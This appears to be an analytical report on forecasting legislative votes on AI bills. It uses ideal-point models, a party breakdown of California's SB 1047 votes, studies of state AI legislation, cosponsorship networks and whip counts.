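The bill lost only two yes votes in the California Senate between May and August, although no votes rose from one to nine. LegiScan's *Votes* (2024) shows that seven senators did not vote in May. A California bill needs a majority of all members, 21 in the Senate and 41 in the Assembly, so not voting has the same effect as voting no. Counted that way, eight senators withheld support in May and ten in August. The main change was that senators who had not voted in May were now willing to oppose the bill on the record. Under this rule, the number of yes votes is a better guide to a bill's support than the margin.

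### A second dimension

If members divide over something other than left and right, the obvious fix is to give each of them a second position. The formula becomes

P(yea) = σ(α + x₁η₁ + x₂η₂)

where x₁ might be the usual left-right position and x₂ an attitude to technology companies. The difficulty is that a model fitted only to votes doesn't know what the second line is about. It finds whatever pattern best explains the votes that the first line gets wrong, and researchers then have to guess at its meaning.

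Gerrish and Blei (2012), in *The Issue-Adjusted Ideal Point Model*, tied the extra dimensions to subjects instead. Their earlier model used a bill's text to predict α and η. This one uses the text to decide how far each legislator moves along the line:

P(yea) = σ(α + (x + z₁θ₁ + z₂θ₂ + …)η)

Each θ is the share of the bill devoted to one subject, and the shares add up to 1. Each z is how far the legislator departs from her usual position on that subject. Gerrish and Blei used 74 subjects, taken from the Congressional Research Service's labels for bills. The method pulls each z toward zero unless there is clear evidence of a departure in the votes, since most legislators follow their usual position on most subjects.

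Suppose a conservative senator at x = 1 distrusts AI companies and has a position of z = −1.5 on AI. For a bill with α = 0 and η = −2, the ordinary left-right model gives her a 12% chance of voting yes. If 80% of the bill is about AI, her position for this vote is 1 + 0.8 × (−1.5) = −0.2, and the chance rises to 60%. If the same provisions make up 5% of a must-pass defense bill with the same α and η, her position is 0.925 and the chance is 14%, so her distrust of AI companies barely affects the forecast.

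Gerrish and Blei fitted the model to votes in Congress from 1999 to 2010. Its most impressive result was on a House resolution honoring AmeriCorps, a national service program. The one-line model got 31 of 408 votes wrong, and the adjusted model got only one wrong. The gain almost disappears on the harder test of predicting votes hidden from the model. The typical probability that the model gave to a member's actual vote rose from 92.6% to 92.7% in the House of 2009–10, and from 83.4% to 83.5% in the Senate.

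The small gain is probably real, because the predictions got worse when Gerrish and Blei shuffled the subjects among the bills, usually worse than those of the left-right model. But the adjustments helped most on procedural votes, such as motions to adjourn, where members stick closer to their party than usual. They made almost no difference on religion, women's issues and military personnel. So a forecaster should want good evidence before assuming that votes on AI follow a dimension of their own. The case for adjusting the model is strongest for individual mavericks. For Ron Paul, a libertarian Republican, the share of votes that the model fitted correctly rose from 83.8% to 87.9%.

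### Both ends against the middle

A federal bill might put light safety duties on AI developers and override stricter state laws. Members on the far left might vote no because it overrides the state laws, and members on the far right because it regulates AI at all, leaving only the center in favor. The usual formula, σ(α + xη), cannot describe this vote because its probability of a yes vote can only rise or only fall from left to right.

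Duck-Mayr and Montgomery (2023), in *Ends Against the Middle*, adapted a model from psychological testing in which support peaks at one point and falls away on both sides. For yes-or-no votes it simplifies to

P(yea) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶜ(2cosh(a(x − m)) − 1))

Here m is the point where support peaks, c sets the level of support at that point, and a sets how quickly it falls. The function cosh(t) = (eᵗ + e⁻ᵗ)/2 equals 1 at t = 0 and grows equally in both directions, which makes the two ends behave alike. With m = 0, c = 2 and a = 2, five legislators would vote as follows:

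| Ideal point | Ends against the middle | Best ordinary model |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 12% | 44% |
| −1 | 53% | 44% |
| 0 | 88% | 44% |
| 1 | 53% | 44% |
| 2 | 12% | 44% |

Opposition is as strong on the left as on the right, so the ordinary model sets η to zero and gives every member the same chance of voting yes. Its expected total is correct, about 2.2 votes out of five, but it doesn't identify which members are likely to vote no. Moving a bill toward the center usually gains votes, but this bill sits exactly where the median legislator wants it and still probably fails, because it has lost support on both the left and the right.

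Duck-Mayr and Montgomery tested their model on survey answers, US Supreme Court decisions and votes in the 2019–20 Congress, and found that it fits the data better than standard methods. In their model, unlike Fowler and Lewis's model of protest voting, opposition from both ends of the left-right scale depends on the bill's position.

### How many AI votes each model needs

The second dimension needs by far the most data, because the forecaster must learn a separate AI adjustment for each member and can learn it only from AI votes. One vote provides θ²η²p(1 − p) of information about a member's adjustment, where θ is the share of the bill about AI. Because θ is squared, a vote on a bill that is half about AI provides a quarter as much information as a vote on a bill entirely about AI.

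For a standard error of 0.3 and η = 2, that is about 15 votes if the member has a 75% chance of voting yes each time, and about 60 if each bill is only half about AI. Both figures are minimums because the calculation assumes everything else in the model is known. Gerrish and Blei had between 345 and 810 House bills per Congress, or roughly five to eleven for each of their 74 subjects if every bill had only one subject. They had between 62 and 101 Senate bills per Congress, or about one per subject.

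| Pattern | What the forecaster has to learn | AI votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| Near-unanimity | That the bill is popular | One vote on a similar bill, if the politics have not changed |
| Second dimension | An AI adjustment for each member | 15 to 60 contested votes |
| Ends against the middle | Three numbers for the bill | One contested vote of a full chamber |

The ends-against-the-middle model needs few votes on AI bills because it takes members' positions from their votes on other subjects. A single contested roll call shows whether the no votes come from both ends of the political spectrum. Before a bill's first vote, the best warning of this pattern is public opposition from progressives and conservatives for opposite reasons.

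No chamber is likely to hold 15 contested votes on AI safety soon. Until one does, a forecaster can estimate second-dimension positions for a few outspoken members from their statements, and should treat the second dimension as extra uncertainty for the other members.

### SB 1047 by party

The Assembly's vote on SB 1047 shows how far party alone can go. The California State Assembly lists names without parties. Adding the parties gives this breakdown:

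| | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 46 | 7 |
| Republicans | 2 | 9 |

The rule that everyone votes with the winning side is wrong about 16 members. The party rule, that each member votes with their own party's majority, is wrong about nine: seven Democrats and two Republicans. It raises accuracy from 75% to 86%, and the proportional reduction in error is (16 − 9)/16, or 44%.

Two other bills from the same day make a useful comparison, because the members and the calendar were the same:

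| Bill | Subject | Vote | Errors, winning side | Errors, party rule | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | AI safety | 48–16 | 16 | 9 | 44% |
| SB 707 | Textile recycling | 61–11 | 11 | 1 | 91% |
| AB 660 | Date labels on food | 61–14 | 14 | 1 | 93% |

On recycling and food labels, all the Democrats who voted were in favor and all but one of the Republicans were opposed. On AI safety, Democrats cast seven of the 16 no votes. Party still mattered, but about half as much as it did on ordinary business regulation.

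Thirteen members, seven Democrats and six Republicans, also avoided the vote. Only 64 members voted on SB 1047, while 77 voted on the bills just before and after it in the journal. If the 13 count as no votes, which is their effect under California's rule, the winning-side rule makes 29 errors and the party rule makes 16, or 45% fewer. This hardly changes the result, but it lowers Democratic support from 87% of those voting to 77% of those present.

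A left-right model may still fit a vote that the party rule predicts poorly. The seven Democrats may have been the most conservative in their party, in which case the cut point falls inside the Democratic party and a single line works well. Members' ideology scores, such as those of Shor and McCarty, can show whether they were. If so, a cut point just to their left would misplace only the two Republicans who voted yes, and the improvement would be 88%. If four of the seven were the most conservative Democrats and the other three were scattered among the liberals, the improvement would be 69%. If all seven were scattered, ideology would predict the vote no better than party does, and the case for a second dimension would be much stronger.

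All seven voted with their party on recycling and food labels that day, so those votes don't help explain their votes on the AI bill. Geography doesn't explain much either. Evan Low, whose district was in Silicon Valley, voted no, but Marc Berman, who represented Palo Alto, voted yes.

Even without ideology scores, a second contested vote could help show whether the division among Democrats is stable. If another AI safety bill also lost seven of the same 53 Democrats, and the two groups of dissenters were unrelated, they would share about one member on average. The chance of sharing four or more would be 0.4%, so a large overlap would suggest a stable division. To show that the division is about AI, the forecaster would have to check that the same members don't also dissent on other kinds of regulation. Turnover makes the comparison harder, since three of the seven had left the Assembly by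 2025.

The Senate's final vote may have been much more partisan, since the chamber had nine Republicans by then and nine senators voted no. If they were the same nine, the party rule makes no errors. Other combinations would give the same total, so a forecaster should check the names before using the vote.

### Thirty-two earlier votes in the states

SB 1047 is one bill in one state. *Investigating the politics and content of US State artificial intelligence legislation* (Parinandi, Crosson and colleagues, 2024) covers 32 roll calls on AI bills from 2019 to 2022, mostly on final passage, with more than 1,700 individual votes. Two people read each bill and classified it as consumer protection if it protected the public from misuse of AI. They included a Colorado bill on how government agencies use facial recognition, but not a Utah bill to bring universities and companies together on AI research.

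On consumer-protection bills, the predicted chance of a yes vote was 99.8% for a Democrat and 84% for a Republican. Regardless of party, the most conservative legislators were about 20 percentage points less likely to vote yes than the most liberal. On the other bills, Parinandi and colleagues found no clear effect of party or ideology.

A frontier-safety bill would count as consumer protection, so the party gap is the relevant result. The gap is statistically solid but almost useless for predicting individual votes. In a chamber with 50 members from each party, the two rates imply about eight no votes, nearly all from Republicans. Most Republicans still vote yes, so the party rule predicts a yes from every member and makes the same eight errors as the winning-side rule.

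The Republican rate also looks out of date for a bill like SB 1047, which won only two of the 11 Republicans who voted. Parinandi and colleagues found that early AI bills divided the parties less than other bills did, but that by 2022 the average AI vote divided them more. With only 32 roll calls over four years, a few contested bills could produce that trend.

There is also a problem with the measure they describe. Their formula, as printed, is

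| |D yea − D nay| − |R yea − R nay| | / 2

The printed formula compares how united each party is and ignores which side each party is on, so a perfect party-line vote scores zero, the same as a unanimous one. SB 1047 scores 0.05. Without the inner absolute values, the formula gives the difference between the parties' shares of yes votes, which is 0.69 for SB 1047. The printed version is probably a mistake, because the simpler one fits how the researchers discuss their results. If they did use the printed version, the trend shows something other than growing conflict between the parties.

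Parinandi and colleagues also studied which states adopt AI laws. States were less likely to adopt them when unemployment or inflation was high, and somewhat more likely when Democrats controlled the whole state government. The inflation result is weak evidence because the study used the national rate, which is the same for every state in a given year. That leaves about six different values, too few to separate the effect of inflation from anything else that changed between 2017 and 2022.

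### What turns an AI bill into a party fight

*How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) tries to explain why some early AI bills split the parties and others did not. It follows the laws of three states through committee hearings, testimony and floor votes:

| State and year | What the bill did | How the parties voted |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho, 2019 | Opened software used in bail decisions to public inspection | Unanimous |
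| Illinois, 2019 | Required consent before AI reviews job interview videos | Both in favor |
| Illinois, 2021 | Made some employers report applicants' race | A small group of Republicans against |
| Colorado, 2021 | Made insurers test their algorithms for discrimination | Party line |
| Colorado, 2022 | Restricted facial recognition by police and schools | Republicans divided |

Jacobson and her coauthors name four triggers of partisanship. One is how supporters define the problem. The Idaho bill originally required proof that the software was free of bias, and it narrowly cleared its committee. After its Republican sponsor dropped that requirement and kept the one for transparency, nobody voted against the revised bill. Another trigger is the choice of policy tool. Illinois Republicans accepted a duty to inform job applicants, but some of them rejected a duty to report statistics to the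 state, even though it carried no penalties.

Who takes part also matters. In the Colorado insurance fight, ten insurance associations faced twelve civil rights and consumer groups, and no academics testified. A year later, six academics supported the facial recognition bill, and only two witnesses testified against it. The last trigger is the policy field a bill falls under. Party positions on policing were already fixed, but the facial recognition bill covered both police and schools, which made it harder to place on a left-right scale. Jacobson and colleagues call the deliberate search for a friendlier field "subsystem shopping".

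In the ideal-point model, these triggers are signs that η is far from zero. A forecaster can check for them once a bill has a text and a witness list, long before a vote. SB 1047 had several. It let the attorney general sue and required yearly outside audits, both much stronger tools than disclosure.

The researchers also surveyed state legislators in late 2021 and early 2022. They emailed 7,355 and heard from 129, none of them in California. About two-thirds of respondents wanted to start regulating AI right away, with no significant difference between the parties. But 67% of Democrats preferred formal regulation, compared with 38% of Republicans. Jacobson and colleagues call the agreement on mild measures a possible "pseudo-consensus", because Republicans may see a disclosure rule as enough regulation, while Democrats may see it as a first step.

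In the finding closest to AI safety, 45% of the legislators would support requiring companies to assess the risks of certain AI products, again without a significant party difference. But only about 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans took part, so the survey could easily miss a true gap of 15 points between the parties. The case studies cover only bills that became law, so they leave out any that failed because of partisanship.

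### Congress in 2026

By 2026 the partisan division over AI had reached Congress. In 2024 a House task force of 12 Republicans and 12 Democrats had agreed on 85 recommendations. Two years later the news outlet NOTUS searched for public statements and bills by every member of Congress and classified 256 members as "positive", "critical" or "mixed" on AI. Nearly 70% of the Republicans were positive and nearly 60% of the Democrats were critical. Fewer than 15% in each party took the opposite view.

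These figures allow the same test as the SB 1047 vote. Guessing "positive" for every Republican and "critical" for every Democrat would be right about 64% of the time, compared with about 40% for guessing the most common category for everyone. Knowing a member's party therefore removes about 40% of the errors, close to the 44% for SB 1047, but the guess is still wrong for about one member in three.

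The Democratic figure depends partly on how members like to describe themselves. NOTUS asked all members whether they agreed with their category. Many Democratic offices objected to "critical", and after the replies that category had a dozen fewer Democrats. Without those changes, almost 70% of Democrats would have been classed as critical, a mirror image of the Republicans. The objections suggest that some Democrats would rather not be seen as opponents of AI, which could matter when the industry actively opposes a bill.

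The survey is also limited for forecasting because it covers less than half of Congress, and members who have said nothing about AI are probably less committed than those who have. It measures attitudes to AI in general, so a senator who wants faster permits for data centers counts as positive, though he might well vote for safety testing.

### Cross-cutting or partisan, subject by subject

The trend in the state votes, the case studies and the NOTUS survey all suggest that AI is becoming more partisan. The best-known federal votes of 2025 suggest the opposite. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium on state AI laws, and the House passed the Take It Down Act by 409 to 2. This is partly because gatekeeping stops many divisive bills from reaching the floor, and partly because "AI" covers several subjects with different politics.

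**Child protection** comes closest to consensus. The Take It Down Act bans the publication of intimate images without consent, including AI-generated ones, and covers adults as well as children. Only two members voted against it. Even if both came from the same party, about 99% or more of each party must have voted yes, so the party rule doesn't improve the forecast. States under both parties also passed the companion chatbot laws of 2026. A forecaster can expect support from both parties for child protection bills, though the Illinois case suggests that stronger enforcement could end that support.

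Preemption divides Republicans from one another more than it divides them from Democrats. The Senate's 99 to 1 vote doesn't show that division. NOTUS notes that the proposal came from House Republicans and drew so much criticism that Senate Republicans had little choice but to reject it. Democrats' votes against preemption are fairly easy to predict from party. To predict a Republican's vote, a forecaster needs to know how that member weighs states' rights against a single national rule, which left-right scores don't measure well.

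**Chip exports** are the hardest issue to place on a left-right scale. Republicans told NOTUS that the United States must stay ahead of China, and some Democrats share the concern. That concern can support blocking sales, to keep advanced chips out of Chinese hands, or allowing them, to keep Chinese companies dependent on American suppliers. A member's party or general attitude to AI is therefore a weak guide to their vote. Votes on the annual defense bill don't help much either, even when it contains chip rules. Until a chamber holds a separate contested vote, a forecaster should rely on members' own statements and use wide margins of error.

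Votes on **frontier safety** partly follow the left-right divide. All three state laws come from states that Democrats control, and SB 1047 won few Republican votes, but the party rule removed less than half of the errors. The most likely pattern is that most Republicans vote against a bill and most Democrats vote for it, while a minority of Democrats side with the industry or don't vote.

Democrats who don't vote yes can decide the outcome where their party has a small majority. In the SB 1047 vote, between 77% and 87% of Democrats and between 12% and 18% of Republicans voted yes, depending on whether the percentages include members who skipped the vote. At those rates, a similar bill would get 51% to 59% of the votes in a chamber that is 60% Democratic, but 47% to 56% in one that is 55% Democratic. It could therefore fail in the second chamber even if Democrats voted as usual on every other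 issue.

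## What sponsors and cosponsor networks reveal

A bill's sponsor introduces it, and other legislators can sign on as cosponsors long before they vote on it. Most AI safety bills never reach a roll call, so these names are often the only record of who supports them.

Members of Congress risk little by cosponsoring a bill, because most bills fail and cosponsors are rarely affected by the result. In *Connecting the Congress* (2006), the political scientist James Fowler notes that Rick Wilson and Cheryl Young, among others, worried in the 1990s that cosponsorship was "cheap talk". But members are selective. From 1973 to 2004, the average House member cosponsored only 3.4% of the measures that colleagues proposed.

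The number of cosponsors is by itself a poor guide to whether a bill will pass, and who they are may be more informative. *A Network-Based Measure of Cosponsorship Influence on Bill Passing* (Sotoudeh, Porter and Krishnagopal, 2024) reports that House bills had about 20 cosponsors on average between 2009 and 2019, yet only 7% to 13% passed the House. In Nay's model, bills with more cosponsors were more likely to be enacted, but in the small study of 150 federal AI bills, those with more sponsors were more likely to stall.

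### Building the network

In a cosponsorship network, each legislator is a node, and signing a colleague's bill creates a link from the cosponsor to the sponsor. Fowler built such networks from 280,000 bills, resolutions and amendments, with more than 2.1 million signatures. He gave each signature a weight of 1/c, where c is the number of cosponsors on the bill, because a lone cosponsor is more likely than one of 200 to know the sponsor.

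For example, Representative Edward Schrock cosponsored three of Todd Akin's bills in 2003–04. Two of them had 92 and 225 cosponsors, and Schrock was the only cosponsor of the third, a small-business bill. His link to Akin therefore has a weight of 1/92 + 1/225 + 1, or about 1.02, nearly all of it from the third bill. The two men chaired subcommittees of the same committee and had worked on that bill together.

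The length of a link between two legislators is 1 divided by its weight, so stronger links are shorter. The distance between two legislators is the length of the shortest route between them, which may run through other legislators. A legislator's connectedness is the number of colleagues divided by the sum of their distances to that legislator.

In an invented four-member legislature, there are four bills:

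| Sponsor | Cosponsors | Weight of each signature |
|---|---|---|
| A | B, C and D | 1/3 |
| B | A | 1 |
| B | C | 1 |
| C | D | 1 |

All three of A's colleagues are at a distance of 3, so A's connectedness is 3/(3 + 3 + 3), or 0.33. A and C are each at a distance of 1 from B. D never signed a bill by B, but D signed C's bill and C signed B's, so D is at a distance of 2. B's connectedness is therefore 3/(1 + 1 + 2), or 0.75. A has more cosponsors, but B is more than twice as connected.

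Weighting each signature by 1/c, where c is the bill's number of cosponsors, makes sense for working out who knows whom, but not for measuring a bill's support. Two hundred signatures at 1/200 each add up to 1, the same total as for a bill with one cosponsor. A forecaster should calculate the sponsor's connectedness from earlier bills and look at the new bill's signatures separately.

Connectedness can also be a poor measure of power. Ron Paul ranked second in the House for connectedness in 2003–04 because he introduced so many bills, although fewer members than average had cosponsored them. Harold Rogers had only one cosponsor that term, but he chaired the subcommittee that wrote the homeland security budget.

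### Do connected sponsors win more votes?

Fowler found that House members whose connectedness was one standard deviation higher passed about 54% more floor amendments, and senators 65% more. These figures are based on the number of amendments passed, not the share that succeeded, so some of the gap may exist only because active members propose more of everything.

His test on final-passage votes is closer to what a forecaster needs. It covers 190 House votes and 15 Senate votes in 2003–04. After allowing for ideology, a sponsor who was one standard deviation more connected got 5.2 more yes votes in the House and 8.2 more in the Senate. Allowing for party as well cut the House figure to 2.6 votes and the Senate figure to 7.7.

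The Senate result looks large but rests on only 15 bills. The regression treats 1,421 votes as separate evidence, even though every vote on a bill shares the same sponsor and therefore the same connectedness score. The real uncertainty is probably much greater than the published standard errors. The regression also controls for ideology using NOMINATE's estimate of each bill's position, which nobody has before the vote.

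In *Legislative Success in a Small World* (2010), Tam Cho and Fowler measured whether the network of Congress as a whole was a "small world", in which members form tight clusters but short chains of cosponsors still connect almost everyone. Congress passed a larger number of important laws in years when the House network had more of this structure, while the Senate's structure made no clear difference. Adding the House measure raised the share of variation their model explained from 31% to 48%. But the study has only 32 observations, one for each year from 1973 to 2004, and does not examine which bills passed.

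In the influence score of Sotoudeh and colleagues, two House members gain influence with each other when the House passes a bill they both signed. The influence from each bill halves every 6, 12 or 24 months. A bill's score is the average or the highest influence among its cosponsors. The researchers conclude that this score indicates passage better than standard network measures do.

However, their formula credits a success to the month the bill was introduced, even if the House passed it much later. A bill introduced in March that passes in November therefore raises its own cosponsors' scores for March, which leaks the outcome into the data used to predict it. To avoid this, a forecaster should count each success only from the day the bill passes.

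### Effective sponsors and their friends

Forecasters can also look at how far a sponsor's earlier bills got. The political scientists Craig Volden and Alan Wiseman developed the legislative effectiveness score to measure this. It tracks each member's bills through five stages: introduction, action in committee, action beyond committee, passage by the chamber and enactment. A substantive bill counts five times as much as a commemorative one, and a major bill ten times as much.

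The score averages a member's shares of the weighted bills that reached each of the five stages, then multiplies by the number of members, which makes the average score 1. For example, a member of a 435-seat House who accounts for 0.2%, 0.3%, 0.4%, 0.5% and 0.6% of the weighted bills at the five stages has an average share of 0.4% and a score of 435 × 0.004, or 1.74. Because few bills become law, each law raises the score far more than an introduction does.

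The score partly measures a member's position in Congress. *Effectiveness of Connected Legislators* (Battaglini, Leone Sciabolazza and Patacchini, 2018) reports an average score of 0.73 for first-term House members and 1.33 for fifth-term members. In a simple regression, chairing a committee was associated with a score 1.97 points higher. A senator who loses a committee chair in January 2027 will still have the high score from the last Congress but not the power that helped produce it.

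Battaglini and colleagues used these scores to test whether connections make legislators more effective. A correlation isn't enough to show this, because a talented legislator may both attract cosponsors and pass bills. The researchers therefore used connections formed outside politics, between members who had attended the same school or university within eight years of each other.

The first step uses these school ties and traits such as party and seniority to predict who cosponsors whose bills. The part of the network that this step doesn't explain may reflect hidden talent, so the second step controls for it when estimating the effect of connections.

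The data cover 2,176 records of House members over five Congresses, from 2005 to 2014. Three standard measures of a member's place in the network were linked to effectiveness before the correction, but not after it. Fowler's connectedness was not tested. A measure from the paper's own theory, in which a legislator benefits from having effective friends, remained significant after the correction.

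This is a serious reason to doubt the older correlations, but the correction isn't conclusive. School ties and differences between Congresses together explain less than 0.1% of the variation in who cosponsors whose bills, so the result depends heavily on the model's other assumptions.

Connections to the other party mattered more than connections within a member's own party. This is consistent with the argument in Justin Kirkland's *The Relational Determinants of Legislative Success* (2011) that weak ties help a bill more than strong ones because close allies would have supported it anyway.

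Fowler, Tam Cho and Fowler, and Battaglini and colleagues all fitted their models to past records and did not test them on later bills, so their results don't show how well sponsor networks forecast new bills. A sponsor's record probably deserves some weight in a forecast, but without a measured gain in accuracy, we can't tell how much.

### Cosponsors from the other party

*Congressional Bipartisanship Scores by Member and Issue Area, 1983–2024* (Dobson and Lollis, 2026) uses 147,669 bills to give each member two scores, which can help in judging whether a bipartisan signature is unusual. "Attract" is the average share of cosponsors on the member's own bills who come from the other party. "Offer" is the share of the member's signatures that go to the other party's bills.

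Both scores count only signatures from the day a bill was introduced. This suits forecasting because later cosponsors may be reacting to the bill's progress. Anyone repeating the analysis will need to compare the dates directly, because Congress's website wrongly labels 28,760 later signatures as original.

A member with few bills can get an extreme score by chance, so Dobson and Lollis also publish a version that pulls each score toward the chamber's average:

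adjusted score = [n/(n + 10)] × own score + [10/(n + 10)] × chamber average

Here n is the number of bills. If the chamber's average is 30%, the score of a senator with one bill and only other-party cosponsors falls from 100% to 36%. The score of a senator with 100 bills falls only from 40% to 39%, so that senator now ranks higher.

The scores measure the party mix of a bill's cosponsors, not how many there are. A Republican's bill with one Democratic cosponsor counts as 100% bipartisan, while a bill with ten cosponsors from each party counts as 50%. Dobson and Lollis cite research linking bipartisan support to committee progress and floor consideration, but they don't use their data set to test whether bills pass. The data set also has no category for AI. Dobson (2025) has collected similar cosponsorship records for state legislatures. Earlier researchers usually had such records for only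 one state or a few sessions.

### Why cosponsored bills might do better

If bills with many or bipartisan cosponsors pass more often, it may be because the cosponsors persuade colleagues, because their signatures reflect support that already existed, or because legislators sign bills that already look likely to advance.

Experts and colleagues can persuade legislators. The Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise* describes field experiments in which the political scientist Adam Zelizer briefed state legislators on pending bills. Those legislators and their office mates became more likely to cosponsor the bills. Christian Fong found that when members of Congress changed committees in the middle of a term, colleagues who often cosponsored bills with them began to vote with them more on the new committee's subjects. Neither study shows that an extra cosponsor makes a bill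 more likely to become law.

Cosponsors' signatures also carry information about a bill's existing support. Kessler and Krehbiel (1996), in *Dynamics of Cosponsorship*, found that the timing of signatures in the House of 1993–94 suggested members were signaling to colleagues more than to voters. Box-Steffensmeier, Christenson and Craig (2019), in *Cue-Taking in Congress*, studied the "Dear Colleague" letters that members send to recruit support. They found that endorsements from well-connected interest groups helped bills gain cosponsors early on, when members knew little about the bills.

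Alison Craig found that members who often sign such letters together attract more cosponsors but are no better at advancing their bills, according to a summary by Battaglini and colleagues.

Cosponsors can help a forecaster predict passage even if they persuade no one, because their signatures reveal support. Whether they persuade anyone matters to an advocate deciding whether to spend a month recruiting them. But a forecaster who uses cosponsor counts risks counting the same evidence twice. Suppose bills with a scheduled markup pass 40% of the time and other bills 3%, regardless of how many cosponsors they have, and that members rush to sign once a markup is scheduled. Cosponsor counts would then predict passage well, but they wouldn't improve the forecast of someone who already knew whether a markup was scheduled.

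Recruitment drives can also make cosponsor counts less predictive. If an advocacy group persuades 30 members to sign a bill they would not otherwise have noticed, those signatures are weaker evidence that the bill will pass than 30 unprompted ones.

### AI bills with sponsors from both parties

Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, have worked together on several AI bills. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025 would send the most advanced models through a federal testing program, and it has not become law. The law firm Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) gives the lead sponsors and status of three other bipartisan bills as of 3 August 2026:

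| Bill | Lead sponsors | What it would do | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| GUARD Act | Senate: Hawley (R), Blumenthal (D). House: Blake Moore (R), Valerie Foushee (D) | Require age checks and disclosures for chatbots | Introduced |
| AI LEAD Act | Senate: Richard Durbin (D), Hawley (R) | Make AI companies liable for harm | Introduced |
| AI Kill Switch Act | House: Ted Lieu (D), Nathaniel Moran (R) | Require the ability to shut systems down, and incident reports within 15 days | Introduced |

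Only the AI Kill Switch Act is an AI safety bill in the narrow sense. Steptoe's tracker lists lead sponsors but not every cosponsor, so a forecaster has to get the full count from Congress.gov. The tracker also labels a bill "Introduced" until a chamber passes it, so a bill with that label may already have made progress.

Hawley and Blumenthal both sit on the Senate Judiciary Committee, and Durbin is its senior Democrat, which helps when a bill concerns liability or crime. But much technology legislation goes to the Commerce Committee, where neither Hawley nor Blumenthal has a seat. Its chair is Ted Cruz, who backed the moratorium on state AI laws. The committee that receives a bill may matter more than the parties of its sponsors.

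These positions will change in January 2027, when Democrats take control of the Senate and Durbin retires. Blumenthal will be in the majority and Hawley in the minority, so a new version of one of their bills might do better with Blumenthal as its sponsor.

The wider record suggests that having sponsors from both parties does not make up for lacking control of a committee. Steptoe lists 37 bills that would restrict AI developers or deployers, counting House and Senate versions together. Twelve have lead sponsors from both parties, and none of those had passed either chamber by August. The only listed bill that had passed a chamber was the KIDS Act, a package on children's online safety. Its one listed sponsor is Brett Guthrie, the Republican chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

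Bipartisan sponsorship may still be useful. If each of the twelve bills had a 10% chance of passing a chamber, there would be a 28% chance that none did, and several were only weeks old. The KIDS Act also includes the text of another bill on the list, the SAFE BOTs Act, whose own status is still "Introduced".

### A broad coalition or two isolated wings

A bill with a conservative and a liberal sponsor may appeal to everyone between them, or only to people like them, such as populists on both sides who distrust large technology companies. If the 15 most liberal and the 15 most conservative senators are the only ones who support such a bill, it will look bipartisan but have only 30 of 100 votes.

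Downes and Waggoner (2021), in *Exploring ideological signals from cosponsorship*, suggest that each cosponsor adds ideological "weight" to a bill, so its position depends on everyone who has signed. Averaging the sponsors' ideal points, however, hides how far apart they are. Sponsors at −0.8 and +0.8 average zero, and so do sponsors at −0.1 and +0.1. A forecaster should look at how the sponsors' positions are spread, and especially whether anyone in the middle has signed.

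A bill from two sponsors who often work together is also weaker evidence of wider support than a bill from a new pair. Fowler found that many of the strongest ties in Congress were between a committee's chair and its senior member from the other party. Hawley and Blumenthal had that relationship in 2023–24, when they led the Judiciary subcommittee on privacy and technology, so another joint bill from them may reflect a good working relationship more than a new coalition.

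The next cosponsors to sign provide the best evidence of whether a bill has broad support. Suppose a forecaster gives a bill a 40% chance of having it. If it does, there is an 80% chance that at least two of the next five cosponsors will be moderates, compared with 20% if only the wings support it. At least two moderates signing would raise the chance of broad support to 73%, and fewer than two would lower it to 14%. These numbers are invented, but they show why five new cosponsors who include moderates can be stronger evidence of broad support than 50 from the wings.

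Support from a committee chair or party leader is even stronger evidence, because these members can help a bill get a vote. The GUARD Act has some support of this kind, since Blake Moore, its Republican sponsor in the House, belongs to his party's leadership team. It also helps to check whether a bill's conservative and liberal sponsors defend the same provisions. If the conservative wants to punish technology companies for censorship and the liberal wants to protect children, an amendment that satisfies one may lose the other's support.

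When a bill is reintroduced in a new Congress, forecasters can compare its sponsors with the earlier list. *Bill Sponsorship and Congressional Support for Policy Proposals* (2005) followed a sample of 60 proposals and suggests using trends in sponsorship to measure support. If the GUARD Act returns in 2027 with the same sponsors, its coalition has probably not grown. New cosponsors from the political center or from the committee handling the bill would be a reason to raise the forecast, even if the total number of sponsors stayed the same.

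## Counting votes before they are cast

Ideal points, bill texts and sponsor lists give only indirect evidence of how members will vote, but party leaders can ask members directly. A whip count is a member-by-member tally of who intends to vote which way, named after the whips, the members responsible for holding their party's votes together. Leaders almost never publish a count before the vote, so outsiders have to build a rougher one from public evidence.

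### How party leaders count

In the US House, the majority leader usually asks the whip for a vote count. The whip sends a question to assistant whips, who each contact an assigned group of colleagues. Whips tend to phrase the question so that "yes" means agreeing with the leaders. Each question is about a particular vote, so one bill may need separate questions on the terms of debate, an expected amendment and final passage. The political scientist C. Lawrence Evans reconstructed this process from former leaders' papers in *Growing the Vote* (2011).

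Whips sort the answers into five categories, plus one for members who give no usable answer. The table shows how majority-party members answered in two periods:

| Answer | 1955–72 | 1997–2002 |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 56.4% | 57.6% |
| Leaning yes | 2.1% | 16.3% |
| Undecided | 13.4% | 11.3% |
| Leaning no | 1.1% | 3.9% |
| No | 11.6% | 4.1% |
| No usable answer | 15.5% | 6.9% |

Assistant whips report back with the names of members who need attention. Leaders then lobby those members, change the bill or offer favors, and the whips ask again. They may draw up five or more lists in the last day or two.

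Some members tell the whips that they would rather vote no but will vote yes "if needed". Evans found 94 recorded cases, more than two-thirds of them under the Republican majority of 1997–2002, and most such promises come too late to be recorded. A bill that looks a few votes short may therefore have enough support to pass. Once leaders have the 218 votes they need, they have reason to let members from difficult districts vote no, so a bill that passes narrowly may have had several more votes in reserve.

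### How well the counts predict votes

Evans compared counts with later roll calls on which each side got at least 10% of the vote. In the Republican years, leaders began with an average of 165 members at "yes" or "leaning yes" and ended with about 196 votes from their party. The party had roughly 225 members, so about 60 started out undecided, opposed or unaccounted for. At least half of them must have voted with the leaders.

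Burden and Frisby (2004), in *Preferences, Partisanship, and Whip Activity in the U.S. House of Representatives*, followed individual House Democrats on 16 bills in 1971–72. Two-thirds of the switches between the count and the vote were toward the leaders' position. That share excludes members who didn't switch, so it doesn't show how many kept their stated position. Evans's averages don't show this either, because they are net figures. For example, if five of the 165 supporters defected, 36 other members must have moved to the leaders' side.

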